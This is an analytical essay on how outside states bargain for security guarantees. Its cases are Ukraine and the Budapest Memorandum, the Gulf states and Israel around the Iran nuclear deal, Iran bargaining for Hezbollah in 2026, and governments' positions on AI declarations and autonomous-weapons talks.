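In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, which limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads. Five months later the Soviet Union had dissolved, and its strategic weapons were in four countries. The American government first let Moscow try to reach a settlement with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan by itself. When that failed, the United States and the four countries signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992.

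Under the Lisbon Protocol, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet Union's duties under START I. Article V of the protocol also required all but Russia to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In a separate letter, Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, promised to eliminate every nuclear weapon in Ukraine within seven years.

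Ukraine had signed, but START I could not enter into force until Russia and the other three republics had exchanged ratification documents with the United States, as the journal Russia in Global Affairs explains. Late in 1992 the Russian parliament added to Ukraine's leverage by requiring that the other three join the NPT before Russia exchanged its documents. Washington was also waiting to move on to START II, which would cut each side to 3,000–3,500 warheads and ban land-based missiles with several warheads. Ukraine could therefore delay both treaties by doing nothing, much as Russia later delayed the Kyoto Protocol.

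### What the government wanted

According to Pifer, Ukrainian officials wanted security guarantees, payment for the uranium, help with the cost of dismantling, and agreement on how and where the destruction would happen.

They had already looked into keeping some of the weapons. Shortly after independence, senior officers of the 43rd Rocket Army, which ran the missiles, spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials reviewing what an independent force would require. The warheads lasted no more than 10 to 15 years. Ukraine had no test site and no supply of tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion and decays over time. The infrastructure would cost billions of dollars. The government accepted that it should give up the weapons but kept quiet about the review. Pifer suggests this may have been because publicity would have weakened its bargaining position. Some members of parliament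 still argued publicly for keeping part of the arsenal, and Washington could not be sure that they would lose.

Ukraine gave up its smaller, tactical warheads early. Kravchuk halted their transfer in March 1992, complaining that he had no guarantee Russia was dismantling them. He resumed it within a month, after Moscow agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling. By May almost all the warheads had left the country, and Ukraine had received nothing for their uranium.

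The American secretary of state, James Baker, was at first reluctant to give Ukraine security assurances because he feared other former Soviet states would ask for them too. An official named James Timbie proposed a document addressed to Ukraine that would collect promises the United States had already made. One was not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none, with an exception for attacks made alongside a nuclear-armed state. The others, from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, were to respect European borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion. Baker agreed because the document created no new obligations. When Ukraine's deputy foreign minister, Borys Tarasyuk, proposed a treaty on security guarantees in July 1993, American officials strongly resisted because they did not want anything that would have to go to the Senate.

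### The parliament sets conditions

In September 1993, Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced that Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia within two years of ratifying START I. The deal collapsed almost at once. Kravchuk's critics at home said he had given up too much for too little, and Russia accused one of his advisers of deleting the word "all" from the text. Russia's negotiator, Yuriy Dubinin, believed the two countries would still have reached an agreement on their own. Ukrainian officials disagreed and turned to Washington.

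On 18 November 1993, Ukraine's parliament ratified START I with conditions that undid much of it. It declared the warheads Ukrainian state property and refused to be bound by Article V, the promise to join the NPT. It committed the country to eliminate only 36 per cent of the launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads (Supreme Rada of Ukraine, 1993). The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that this came to 63 missiles and 520 warheads, although Kravchuk had asked parliament to apply the treaty to every missile and warhead. Ukraine would exchange ratification documents only after it obtained security guarantees, foreign money, control over the dismantling, and compensation that included the tactical warheads.

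Ukraine's parliament wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations never to use nuclear or conventional forces against Ukraine, to respect its borders and to refrain from threats and economic pressure. This condition did not require anybody to defend the country. In English, such promises are usually called assurances, which are weaker than guarantees. In a separate paragraph, the parliament recommended negotiations on "international guarantees" but did not define them.

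Russia rejected the resolution a week later. In a government statement sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 26 November 1993 from the Permanent Representative* (Vorontsov, 1993), it argued that the conditions defeated the purpose of START I. It said it could no longer service the missiles and hinted at action by the Security Council. It also claimed to have given Ukraine "all the necessary guarantees of its security" under international law.

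The American embassy in Kyiv thought the vote might help. A former Ukrainian diplomat later said much the same, explaining that the vote had set out what Ukraine needed to proceed. It also gave Kravchuk a credible reason to ask for more, since he could point to a parliament that had just defied him.

### The exchange

American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators settled all but two points in Washington on 3 and 4 January 1994. Ukraine would accept a deadline of 1 June 1996 for moving the warheads but did not want its parliament to know the date. Russia would write off Ukrainian energy debts to pay for the tactical warheads but did not want other former Soviet republics to know. The Americans suggested putting both commitments in private letters between the presidents.

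Kravchuk was having second thoughts when Bill Clinton stopped in Kyiv on 12 January. Clinton told him that backing out could seriously damage relations with the United States, and Kravchuk gave way. He, Clinton and Yeltsin signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow two days later.

| What Ukraine asked for | What it received |
|---|---|
| Protection after disarmament, if possible by treaty | Assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, with separate ones from France and China |
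| The value of the uranium in the strategic warheads | Reactor fuel from Russia, less the cost of converting the uranium |
| Payment for the tactical warheads | A debt write-off of $400–520 million |
| Help with the cost of destroying missiles, silos and bombers | At least $175 million from the United States at first, and more later |
| Proof that Russia would not reuse the warheads | Ukrainian experts could monitor the dismantling |
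| Recognition as owner of the weapons | Recognition as a Soviet successor state under START I, but not as the owner |

Ukraine and Russia divided the uranium trade into stages, so neither had to trust the other with everything at once. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads and receive fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start, so the United States advanced it $60 million. The security assurances, by contrast, would come only once Ukraine had joined the NPT and START I had entered into force.

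Holding out does not explain everything Ukraine obtained. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave the negotiators much less trouble, yet in the same statement the three presidents recognised that both countries should also be compensated for their uranium. The two may have benefited from Ukraine's bargaining, or Washington may have thought payment fair in any case. The debt write-off is better evidence of leverage. Russia had taken the tactical warheads two years earlier and refused to supply fuel in return, but it eventually paid for them by writing off debt because Ukraine still had the strategic warheads.

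Ukraine's parliament lifted its objection to Article V on 3 February 1994, citing the results of the January meeting among its reasons, as a United Nations copy of the resolution shows. It did not approve joining the NPT until November, when it again described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. Russia would not accept this description, so Ukraine attached a diplomatic note stating that it was joining as a state without nuclear weapons. The parties agreed on the wording of the note a few hours before the ceremony in Budapest on 5 December, where START I entered into force.

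### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, has six numbered paragraphs, five of which open with the three powers "reaffirming" a commitment. They restate their duty "to refrain from the threat or use of force" against Ukraine and their commitment to respect its existing borders. These promises concern their own conduct, and none of the three undertakes to act against another signatory that breaks its word.

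The fourth paragraph comes closest to a promise of help. The three powers would "seek immediate United Nations Security Council action to provide assistance" if Ukraine suffered or was threatened with aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". On the most natural reading, a conventional invasion would not trigger this commitment. Russia could also veto any Council action. The sixth paragraph, which Ukraine valued highly, commits all four states to consult if a question arises about the commitments.

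Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance". American officials therefore stated for the negotiating record that the word would carry the weaker meaning, "assurance", and both delegations confirmed that they understood. Ukraine nevertheless published the memorandum among its international treaties. In October 2014, months after Russia had seized Crimea, Ukraine registered the text with the United Nations.

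Registering the memorandum could not oblige Washington or London to defend Ukraine, because the signatories had left out that duty. Russia broke its promises under the memorandum when it took Crimea and fought in the Donbas region in 2014, and again when it launched a full invasion in 2022. According to Pifer's CISAC article, American officials had said that Washington would act, but had ruled out sending troops. They did not discuss what the United States would do instead, because neither side foresaw an invasion. By the end of 2024 the United States had provided well over $100 billion in military and financial aid. Pifer considers this consistent with what the officials had said, though the American government also had its own reasons to oppose a Russian victory.

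### Could Ukraine have kept usable weapons?

Since the invasion, many Ukrainians have questioned the decision to disarm. Those who argue that Ukraine had a real alternative point partly to its industry. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* quotes a memo in which James Woolsey, later Clinton's CIA director, concluded that Ukraine had a military-industrial complex "capable of supporting a nuclear-armed state". Pifer agrees that Ukraine had the expertise to maintain missiles. A Ukrainian factory had built the SS-24, the more modern of the two missile types on its soil.

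Warheads were a harder problem, because most of the facilities that built and serviced them were in Russia and Ukraine's economy was shrinking fast. Pifer also doubts that a Ukrainian arsenal would have been safe. Russia could have destroyed most of it in a first strike and still had enough weapons to devastate Ukraine. It might even have gone to war in 1994 to keep Ukraine from becoming a nuclear power, and the West would not have supported Ukraine.

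Woolsey and Pifer answered different questions. A country with Ukraine's engineers could probably have built a small nuclear force, given enough years and money. It is far more doubtful that it could have survived those years, isolated and next to Russia. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) concludes from declassified American documents that Ukraine bargained hard and made a trade very much in its own interest. The warheads were deteriorating, so their bargaining value would have fallen the longer Kyiv waited.

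Ukraine probably could not have obtained a stronger security promise either. Pifer expects the talks would have stalled if Ukraine had insisted on a commitment to defend it. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, did not take even the weaker request very seriously. When a congressional delegation reported that Ukrainians wanted assurances written into American law, he called it "a Rodney Dangerfield problem", after the comedian who always complained that he got no respect.

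### The Gulf states before the Iran agreement

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme for a period of years in exchange for relief from sanctions. Israel and the Gulf monarchies did not take part in the negotiations, and the agreement did not require their consent. They feared that Iran would spend the money it gained from sanctions relief on missiles and allied armed groups, and that it could expand its nuclear programme once the limits expired.

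The Gulf states asked for protection before the negotiators had finished. In May, the United Arab Emirates' ambassador in Washington said publicly that a gentleman's agreement with the United States was no longer enough and his country needed something in writing. White House officials ruled out a new defence treaty. President Obama instead invited the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council to Camp David, where they issued a joint statement on 14 May. King Salman of Saudi Arabia stayed away, which many took as a sign of displeasure.

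Under the joint statement, if a Gulf state faced external aggression, the United States would work with its partners to determine urgently what action might be appropriate, possibly including military force. This was stronger language than Ukraine obtained in the Budapest Memorandum, which does not mention defending it by force. American bases in the region also made the commitment more credible. But the United States remained free to decide against fighting. The governments also agreed to speed up arms transfers and cooperate on missile defence.

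In return, the Gulf states endorsed the idea of a comprehensive and verifiable agreement with Iran. Their foreign ministers welcomed the final text in August. This order of events is consistent with a side guarantee having helped to win their acquiescence. It is harder to say how much of the military cooperation was new, because the United States had been selling these governments large amounts of arms for years.

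### Was Israel's aid compensation?

Israel wanted to stop or change the Iran nuclear agreement. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke against it to a joint meeting of Congress in March 2015, and in May Congress gave itself the right to review the result. In September, opponents in the Senate won 58 votes, two short of the 60 needed to bring a resolution of disapproval to a final vote. During this fight, Netanyahu put off talks about a new military aid package because accepting one could have looked like accepting the agreement.

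A year later, in September 2016, the two governments signed a memorandum promising Israel $38 billion in military aid over fiscal years 2019 to 2028. The previous memorandum, worth $30 billion, was due to expire in 2018, and the two governments would almost certainly have replaced it even without the Iran agreement, which news reports often cited as background.

The headline increase of $8 billion overstates the gain, because the new total included $5 billion for missile defence, which Congress had previously funded separately. Without that money, the total rose from $30 billion to $33 billion. American consumer prices rose by about 16 per cent between 2007, when the governments signed the earlier memorandum, and 2016, so the older sum would have been worth nearly $35 billion in 2016 money. Israel also agreed to phase out its right to spend about a quarter of the aid on its own industry.

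On these figures, little of the aid looks like compensation. The exact share is unknowable because we can't observe what Washington would have offered without the Iran agreement. If a tighter budget might have meant less aid in that case, part of the $33 billion was compensation. But the timing counts against reading the aid as payment for consent, because the agreement had survived Congress a year earlier and Israel still opposed it.

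### Influence after the signing

Ukraine had the legal power to block START I, while Israel and the Gulf states relied on their influence in Washington. None of them obtained a binding defense commitment. In both periods, American officials avoided a treaty that would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Ukraine used its legal position to obtain fuel, debt relief and money, which were a far smaller burden on Washington and Moscow than a duty to fight.

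Ukraine kept some leverage over its partners while the warheads were being shipped out. In May 1996 a dispute over the promised debt write-off threatened to stop the last shipments, but Russia and Ukraine settled it in time. Ukraine's leverage ended when the final two trains left on 31 May.

Neither the Camp David statement nor the aid memorandum required its recipients to support the Iran agreement, so Israel could keep campaigning against it. The agreement was especially vulnerable to such pressure because Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, and his successor could leave it without asking Congress. On 30 April 2018 Netanyahu presented files that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran and argued that Iran had lied about its past nuclear work. Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal eight days later, and Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates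 welcomed it. Trump had attacked the agreement throughout his 2016 campaign, so he may have needed little persuading.

Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. An agreement does not bar outsiders from attacking a party's facilities, and Israel, which was not a party, bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

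## What changes when a patron bargains for an armed group outside the deal?

Ukraine and the Gulf states bargained for themselves, but in 2026 Iran bargained for Hezbollah, an armed movement in Lebanon. Hezbollah had no seat at the talks between Israel and Lebanon, and the United States, which classifies it as a terrorist organisation, does not speak to it directly. Iran was also outside those talks, but it was negotiating with the United States to end a wider war and insisted that any agreement cover Lebanon.

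The wider war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Hezbollah joined on 2 March by firing rockets at Israel to avenge the killing of Iran's supreme leader, according to The Straits Times' *Hezbollah rejects deal with Israel, which expects ‘extended stay’ in Lebanon* (2026). Israel responded with air strikes and invaded southern Lebanon. In mid-April Israel and Lebanon agreed to a ten-day ceasefire (Jewish Virtual Library, *Ten Day Cessation of Hostilities to Enable Peace Negotiations*, 2026), but the fighting continued.

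| Actor | Israel–Lebanon talks | US–Iran talks | Position on Israeli withdrawal in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Signatory | Outsider | Its troops would stay until Hezbollah gave up its weapons |
| Lebanon | Signatory | Outsider | Israel should leave so that the Lebanese army could deploy up to the border |
| United States | Mediator, and signatory of the June framework | Signatory | Withdrawal in phases, as Hezbollah disarmed |
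| Iran | Outsider | Signatory | The war would not be over until Israel left |
| Hezbollah | Outsider | Outsider | Withdrawal had to come first |

### A ceasefire that needed Hezbollah

On 3 June Israel and Lebanon agreed to a ceasefire that depended on Hezbollah, which had not agreed to it. The *Joint Statement of the United States of America, Republic of Lebanon* (Jewish Virtual Library, 2026) required Hezbollah to stop firing completely and remove all its fighters from the area south of the Litani River. Israel accepted no matching duty. The United States also insisted that any agreement to stop the fighting come directly from the two governments and "not through any separate track", a condition presumably aimed at Iran.

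KBIA's *Hezbollah rejects ceasefire deal agreed on by Israel and Lebanon* (2026) reported that Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, called the talks "absurd, humiliating and insulting". The group told Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, that it would accept a ceasefire only if it began with an Israeli withdrawal. Aoun said the ceasefire would take effect within 24 hours of approval by everyone concerned, especially Hezbollah, which in practice gave the group a veto.

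The veto could stop the ceasefire but could not make Israel leave Lebanon. Israel had held five positions there before the war and now occupied large parts of the south. Its defence minister, Israel Katz, said it would not withdraw and wanted to keep attacking Hezbollah. As a compromise, the speaker of Lebanon's parliament suggested that Hezbollah's fighters and Israel's troops leave the south at the same time, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying Reuters.

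Hezbollah's demand differed from Rhee's. He asked an ally to promise to defend him, while Hezbollah wanted its enemy to leave.

### Linking the two negotiations

Iran said it would not agree to a ceasefire with the United States and Israel unless there was also one in Lebanon. Hezbollah had little to offer Israel except quiet on the border, and Israel preferred to keep fighting. But Iran could offer the United States limits on its nuclear programme and the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route, and the United States had influence over Israel. Iran's demand therefore gave Hezbollah a way to pressure Israel through Tehran and then Washington.

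In the earlier bargaining model, the linkage raised D, the loss from ignoring the outsider, because the United States could now lose its agreement with Iran if fighting in Lebanon continued. But the United States would bear that loss, so it would affect Israel's decisions only if the United States were willing to pressure Israel.

The United States did press Israel, up to a point. Israel bombed Dahieh, a suburb of Beirut, hours before the US–Iran agreement was complete. Donald Trump said publicly that the strike was "not proportional" and that Netanyahu needed to act more responsibly in Lebanon, Ynet reported on 16 June. The strike also shows a weakness of linking Lebanon to the deal. Israel was not a party to the US–Iran deal, as it had not been in 2015, and once the deal covered Lebanon, Israel could endanger it by continuing to fight there. It is unclear whether Israel intended this.

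### The US–Iran memorandum

Trump and Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding on 17 June, with Pakistan's prime minister signing as mediator. It gave them 60 days, extendable by mutual consent, to negotiate a final deal. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) contains two provisions that matter for Lebanon.

In paragraph 1, the two governments "and their allies in the current war" declare an immediate and permanent end to military operations "on all fronts, including in Lebanon". The paragraph also refers to "ensuring the territorial integrity and sovereignty of Lebanon". Paragraph 13 makes negotiations on the final deal conditional on both sides starting and continuing to carry out paragraph 1 and four other paragraphs. Iran could therefore cite fighting in Lebanon as grounds for refusing to negotiate.

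The text does not use the word "withdrawal". The phrase about territorial integrity is missing from an earlier version, published in CNN's *Memorandum of understanding between the US and Iran* (2026), which came from an American official. Iran may have won the phrase late in the talks, but its foreign ministry was already citing similar language on 15 June, according to Iran International's *Iran says Lebanon integral to US memorandum of understanding* (2026), so two drafts may have been circulating at once.

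Iran's reading has some support, because a foreign army occupying part of Lebanon is hard to reconcile with the country's territorial integrity. But the memorandum sets no date for Israel to withdraw and makes no one responsible for enforcing a withdrawal. Israel had not signed it, and two states cannot normally bind a third without its consent.

### The Israel–Lebanon framework

Nine days later, Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed their own framework in Washington. Under the text published by the Center for Israel Education (2026), the Lebanese army would take control of the south as Hezbollah and other armed groups disarmed, and Israeli troops would "progressively redeploy" out of the country. The process would begin in two pilot zones. A security annex was meant to fill in the specifics, but according to the Middle East Institute, neither the framework nor a leaked version of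 the annex contained much detail about how this would work.

Several clauses seem intended to exclude Iran. Lebanon asserted its "exclusive sovereign authority to make war and peace", and both governments affirmed that no third party could exercise their right of self-defence for them. *Framework deal rewrites Israel–Lebanon relations if it survives implementation* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) lists the separation of Lebanon from Iran among the main principles. Israel's ambassador said "Iran is out, Hezbollah is out" at the signing.

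Qassem declared the framework "null and void" the next day and demanded that the US–Iran memorandum be carried out instead, claiming rights under an agreement that his movement had not signed either.

Each side described the texts in the way that suited it. In the table below, the June claims about the memorandum come from Ynet, and those about the framework come from The Straits Times.

| Claim | What the text provides |
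|---|---|
| Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi: the war has not fully ended unless Israel leaves the areas it occupied | An end to military operations and a reference to Lebanon's territorial integrity, but no withdrawal clause |
| Hezbollah: Iran has guaranteed that it will sign no final nuclear deal unless Israel withdraws | No such condition; the promise, if Iran made it, was outside the memorandum |
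| Netanyahu: the Lebanese clause does not bind Israel | The declaration covers "allies", but Israel did not sign it |
| Katz: no redeployment until Hezbollah disarms throughout Lebanon | Redeployment in phases, starting with two pilot zones |
| Netanyahu: the United States and Lebanon have recognised Israel's right to a security zone | Withdrawal depends on disarmament, but there is no mention of a security zone |

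The framework supported Katz's refusal to withdraw fully better than his refusal to withdraw partially. Under its terms, disarmament "in all of Lebanon" would end any need for Israeli troops there, but the troops can leave one zone before armed groups elsewhere have disarmed. Katz accepted a partial redeployment two days after ruling out any, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to withdraw partially from s. Lebanon while LAF removes Hezbollah*.

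### From July to December

The US–Iran memorandum broke down first. Iran attacked ships that it claimed were passing through the Strait of Hormuz without its permission, and the United States resumed air strikes (The Standard, *With US-Iran Trust Broken Again, Can Pakistan Bring Them Back To Talks?*). Trump declared the memorandum "over" in the second week of July. The 60 days ran out in August without a final deal, as Iran's state-run Press TV acknowledged in *Islamabad MoU* (2026).

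Israeli forces did leave at least one town, Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh, and Lebanese troops began moving in on 21 July, according to a Lebanese security official cited in Al-Monitor's *Lebanese army deploys in southern town after Israeli withdrawal, official says* (2026). The United States had announced an earlier withdrawal, in June, but Ynet's *Israel withdraws from parts of southern Lebanon buffer zone, US says* (2026) reported that Israel and Lebanon both denied it.

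The process then stalled. In September Israeli defence officials complained that Lebanese troops were avoiding searches of homes and suspected Hezbollah sites (Ben Kimon, *Lebanon disarmament plan stalls as Hezbollah shifts to guerrilla tactics*, 2026). Aoun said in November that Israel had not implemented the framework, and his prime minister, Nawaf Salam, said formal talks were on hold because of Israel's elections (Libnanews, *South Lebanon*). Israeli forces were still on about 232 square miles of Lebanese territory, nearly 6 per cent of the country (UA.News, *UNIFIL to end Lebanon peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31*, citing Defense News). Lebanon's health ministry counted 4,390 deaths between 2 March and 5 November (Shafaq News, *Israel ties withdrawal to Hezbollah, Hamas disarmament*, 2026).

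At the start of December, neither negotiation had produced a final agreement. Trump said on 1 December that the United States was "not looking for an agreement in any way, shape, or form" with Iran (LBCI, *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran*, 2026). Israeli and Lebanese officers were due to meet the following week (Magid, *Israeli, Lebanese military officials to meet next week*, 2026).

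### What the linkage achieved

The linkage clearly changed the US–Iran memorandum, which would hardly have made Lebanon a condition for further talks if Iran had not insisted. It may also have delayed the signing. A senior Hezbollah official claimed that Iran waited to see whether Israel would observe the ceasefire in Lebanon. Any delay was short, because an American official had predicted on 12 June that the signing was days away.

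The memorandum collapsed when fighting resumed over shipping. Lebanon was not the immediate cause, although in Anadolu's *Ambiguities leave Iran-US peace memorandum vulnerable to collapse*, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group listed the agreement's reach into Lebanon among its biggest ambiguities.

In Lebanon, the linkage seems to have helped reduce the violence. The ceasefires of April and early June had failed, but fighting decreased after the United States and Iran reached their agreement. The Hezbollah official said his group had taken no offensive action against Israel since the announcement. The calmer period therefore came through the "separate track" that Washington had rejected on 3 June. Israel also had other reasons to hold back, including Trump's criticism, so Iran may not deserve all the credit.

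There is much less evidence that the linkage produced a withdrawal. Israel left Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh about two weeks after Trump declared the memorandum over, and did so under the framework that Hezbollah had rejected. The linkage did not stop Israel and Lebanon from signing that framework, and the clauses excluding Iran followed a policy the three governments had already stated on 3 June.

### The patron's choice

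A patron that bargains for its client usually wants other things more. Under the memorandum, Iran would get immediate permission to export oil and an end to the American naval blockade within 30 days. If Iran had refused to sign until Israel left Lebanon, it might have lost both.

A patron can sign without its client's demand or hold out for it. Suppose the deal is worth V to the patron, and the patron loses L if it drops the demand, including the damage to its reputation with other clients. If it signs without the demand, it gets V − L. If it holds out, the other side meets the demand with probability r, and the patron gets V; otherwise the deal fails and the patron gets nothing. Holding out is better only if rV > V − L, or L > (1 − r)V. With invented numbers, if V is 100 and r is 0.8, the patron holds out when L is more than 20, but if r is only 0.2, L must exceed 80.

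Netanyahu's public refusal to withdraw made a low r likely. Iran avoided both choices by signing a text vague enough to let it say the demand still stood. Hezbollah went along with this: on 4 June it had insisted that withdrawal come first, but by 16 June it was describing withdrawal as something further US–Iran talks would achieve. Those talks opened in Switzerland on 22 June, according to Savage Minds' *Iran-US Peace Deal Expires*, while Israeli troops were still in Lebanon. Iran had traded away the order of events Hezbollah wanted, even if it had not given up the demand for withdrawal.

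Iran also faced a risk because continued talks depended on peace in Lebanon. Either a Hezbollah attack or an Israeli strike there could have disrupted negotiations that mattered far more to Tehran than the disputed territory. A patron can reduce this risk by restraining its client, but it has no such control over the client's enemy.

Iran kept the linkage even after the memorandum failed. In November, its parliamentary speaker said Lebanon had a special place among Tehran's conditions for talks with Washington, according to the Russian-language Вестник Кавказа's *Мир на Ближнем Востоке невозможен без нормализации в Ливане*.

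### Lebanon as a bargaining chip

The Lebanese government had not asked Iran to negotiate for it. LB.ua reports that in early June Aoun accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of using Lebanon as a bargaining chip in their talks with the United States, and called this unacceptable. He had a political interest in saying so, since his government was trying to show that it, not Hezbollah or Iran, spoke for the country. But the complaint was also fair, because Iran was offering or withholding peace in Lebanon partly to obtain oil sales and sanctions relief.

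Aoun objected to Iran doing the bargaining and to what it might accept in exchange, but he still wanted much of what it was asking for. The day after signing the framework, he asked Trump to press Israel to withdraw. By November, according to Libnanews, sources in his office were arguing that withdrawal, aid to the army and the start of reconstruction should come before discussion of Hezbollah's weapons. That sequence is close to Hezbollah's and nearly the reverse of the framework's.

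### Does the case fit the research?

Cunningham found that civil wars last longer when a foreign state joins with its own agenda. Iran's agenda included lifting American sanctions and settling who controlled the Strait of Hormuz, so its terms for peace in Lebanon depended partly on disputes that neither Israel nor Lebanon could resolve. When the United States and Iran began fighting over shipping again, Hezbollah lost most of the indirect pressure on Israel that Iran had provided.

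The weeks after the memorandum were calmer. Once Iran had obtained some of what it wanted, it was apparently able to bring Hezbollah into a ceasefire that Israel and Lebanon had failed to secure by themselves. An outside state with its own agenda can therefore shorten the fighting if someone satisfies that agenda, although Cunningham's results suggest that satisfying it is difficult.

The case is a weak test of his finding. The main fighting was between Israel and Hezbollah, so it was not an ordinary civil war, and nobody can know how long it would have lasted without Iran. Iran also doesn't explain the whole deadlock. Even if it had dropped every condition concerning Lebanon, Israel would still have wanted Hezbollah to disarm before Israeli troops left, and Hezbollah would still have refused.

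## Have states outside AI agreements demanded guarantees?

Governments have refused to sign AI agreements, weakened them from inside and criticised them from outside. There is no public record of one offering to let an AI agreement proceed in exchange for a guarantee of its own security. China has come closest to setting conditions. Its officials raised American chip controls at official AI talks in 2024, and in August 2026 a Chinese social media account that often signals official thinking named a condition for serious discussions. That condition concerned rules for American companies, and the two governments reached an agreement within four weeks, with no sign that Washington had met the condition.

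### Four declarations and a convention

AI summits usually end with a declaration that governments can choose whether to endorse. Of four such declarations, the United States and China both endorsed one, only the United States endorsed another, only China endorsed a third, and neither endorsed the remaining one.

In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Nearly 100 countries took part. The United States endorsed the text, but China did not. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Russia did not take part because the organisers had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine.

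In Paris five months later, China signed and the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Britain said it objected to how the text dealt with global governance and national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his summit speech that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. Neither government publicly named anything the others could give it in return for signing.

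The next summit on military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its principles, and that the United States and China did not. There is no public record of either country asking for anything in return for endorsing them.

Later that month, both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, as did the United Kingdom and more than 80 others. The American government still rejected global governance of AI, as Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said at the summit. No side payment is known to explain why it signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris. The simplest explanation is that it found the New Delhi text harmless.

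All four declarations went ahead. In the earlier bargaining model, k is what the signatories lose by bypassing an outsider. For a voluntary declaration, k is small because the organisers can publish the same text with fewer names. The absence of a leading AI power makes the declaration less useful, but the signatories have little reason to offer much for one more signature.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a better test because it binds its parties. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Non-members can also join, and the United States signed on the first day, along with the United Kingdom and the European Union. The convention enters into force once any five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, so no single state has the kind of veto that Russia held over the Kyoto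 Protocol.

The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. A government worried about its security therefore had little need for a separate guarantee. Each party can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. China did not help draft the convention and has made no known demand about it.

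### The autonomous-weapons talks

Any state in the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons can block a text, not just decline to join it, because every participating state must agree. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. A group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to propose elements of a possible agreement, but did not have to say whether it should be legally binding.

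In September 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, Brazil spoke for 42 parties that were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the group's draft. Other states answered that existing law was sufficient and that the experts should keep discussing how it applied. Pakistan was among the 42, although it has for years blocked talks on fissile material at the Conference on Disarmament, so a state that uses a veto in one forum may still be eager for a treaty in another.

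Much of the argument was about which weapons to leave unregulated. India, Japan and Singapore, among others, wanted the definition to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets by themselves. Most states thought the word "identify" might narrow the talks too much. The United States accepted that human judgment and control help armed forces comply with the law, but denied that the law already requires them. A state that wins such an argument remains free to build a weapon without needing a guarantee from anyone.

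The parties took up the question at a week-long conference in November 2026. Seven countries, all of them among Brazil's 42, proposed opening negotiations on rules to stop or limit machines from killing without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, the conference instead agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" on a possible accord and did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that others might view it less favorably.

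Activists blamed military powers, including Russia and the United States, for blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups complained most about Russia. These critics had campaigned for a treaty and were bound to be disappointed, but their account is consistent with both countries' votes a year earlier against the General Assembly's resolution on these weapons.

Russia and the United States took part in the November decision as members of the process, so they were not obstructing it as non-signatories. They also had little reason to bargain for a guarantee, because under a consensus rule a state can get a weaker mandate by withholding its agreement from a stronger one. They did let the talks continue, which keeps the subject in a forum where they have a veto.

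### Washington and Beijing start to talk

The American and Chinese governments first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023, when their leaders met in Woodside, California. Officials followed up in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The former officials the newspaper names are all American, so the Chinese delegation might describe the meeting differently.

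The two governments nevertheless agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The newspaper mentions no concession on chips in exchange.

The official talks then stopped until May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing. Anthropic's Mythos model, which could break into computer systems, had alarmed both governments. After the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

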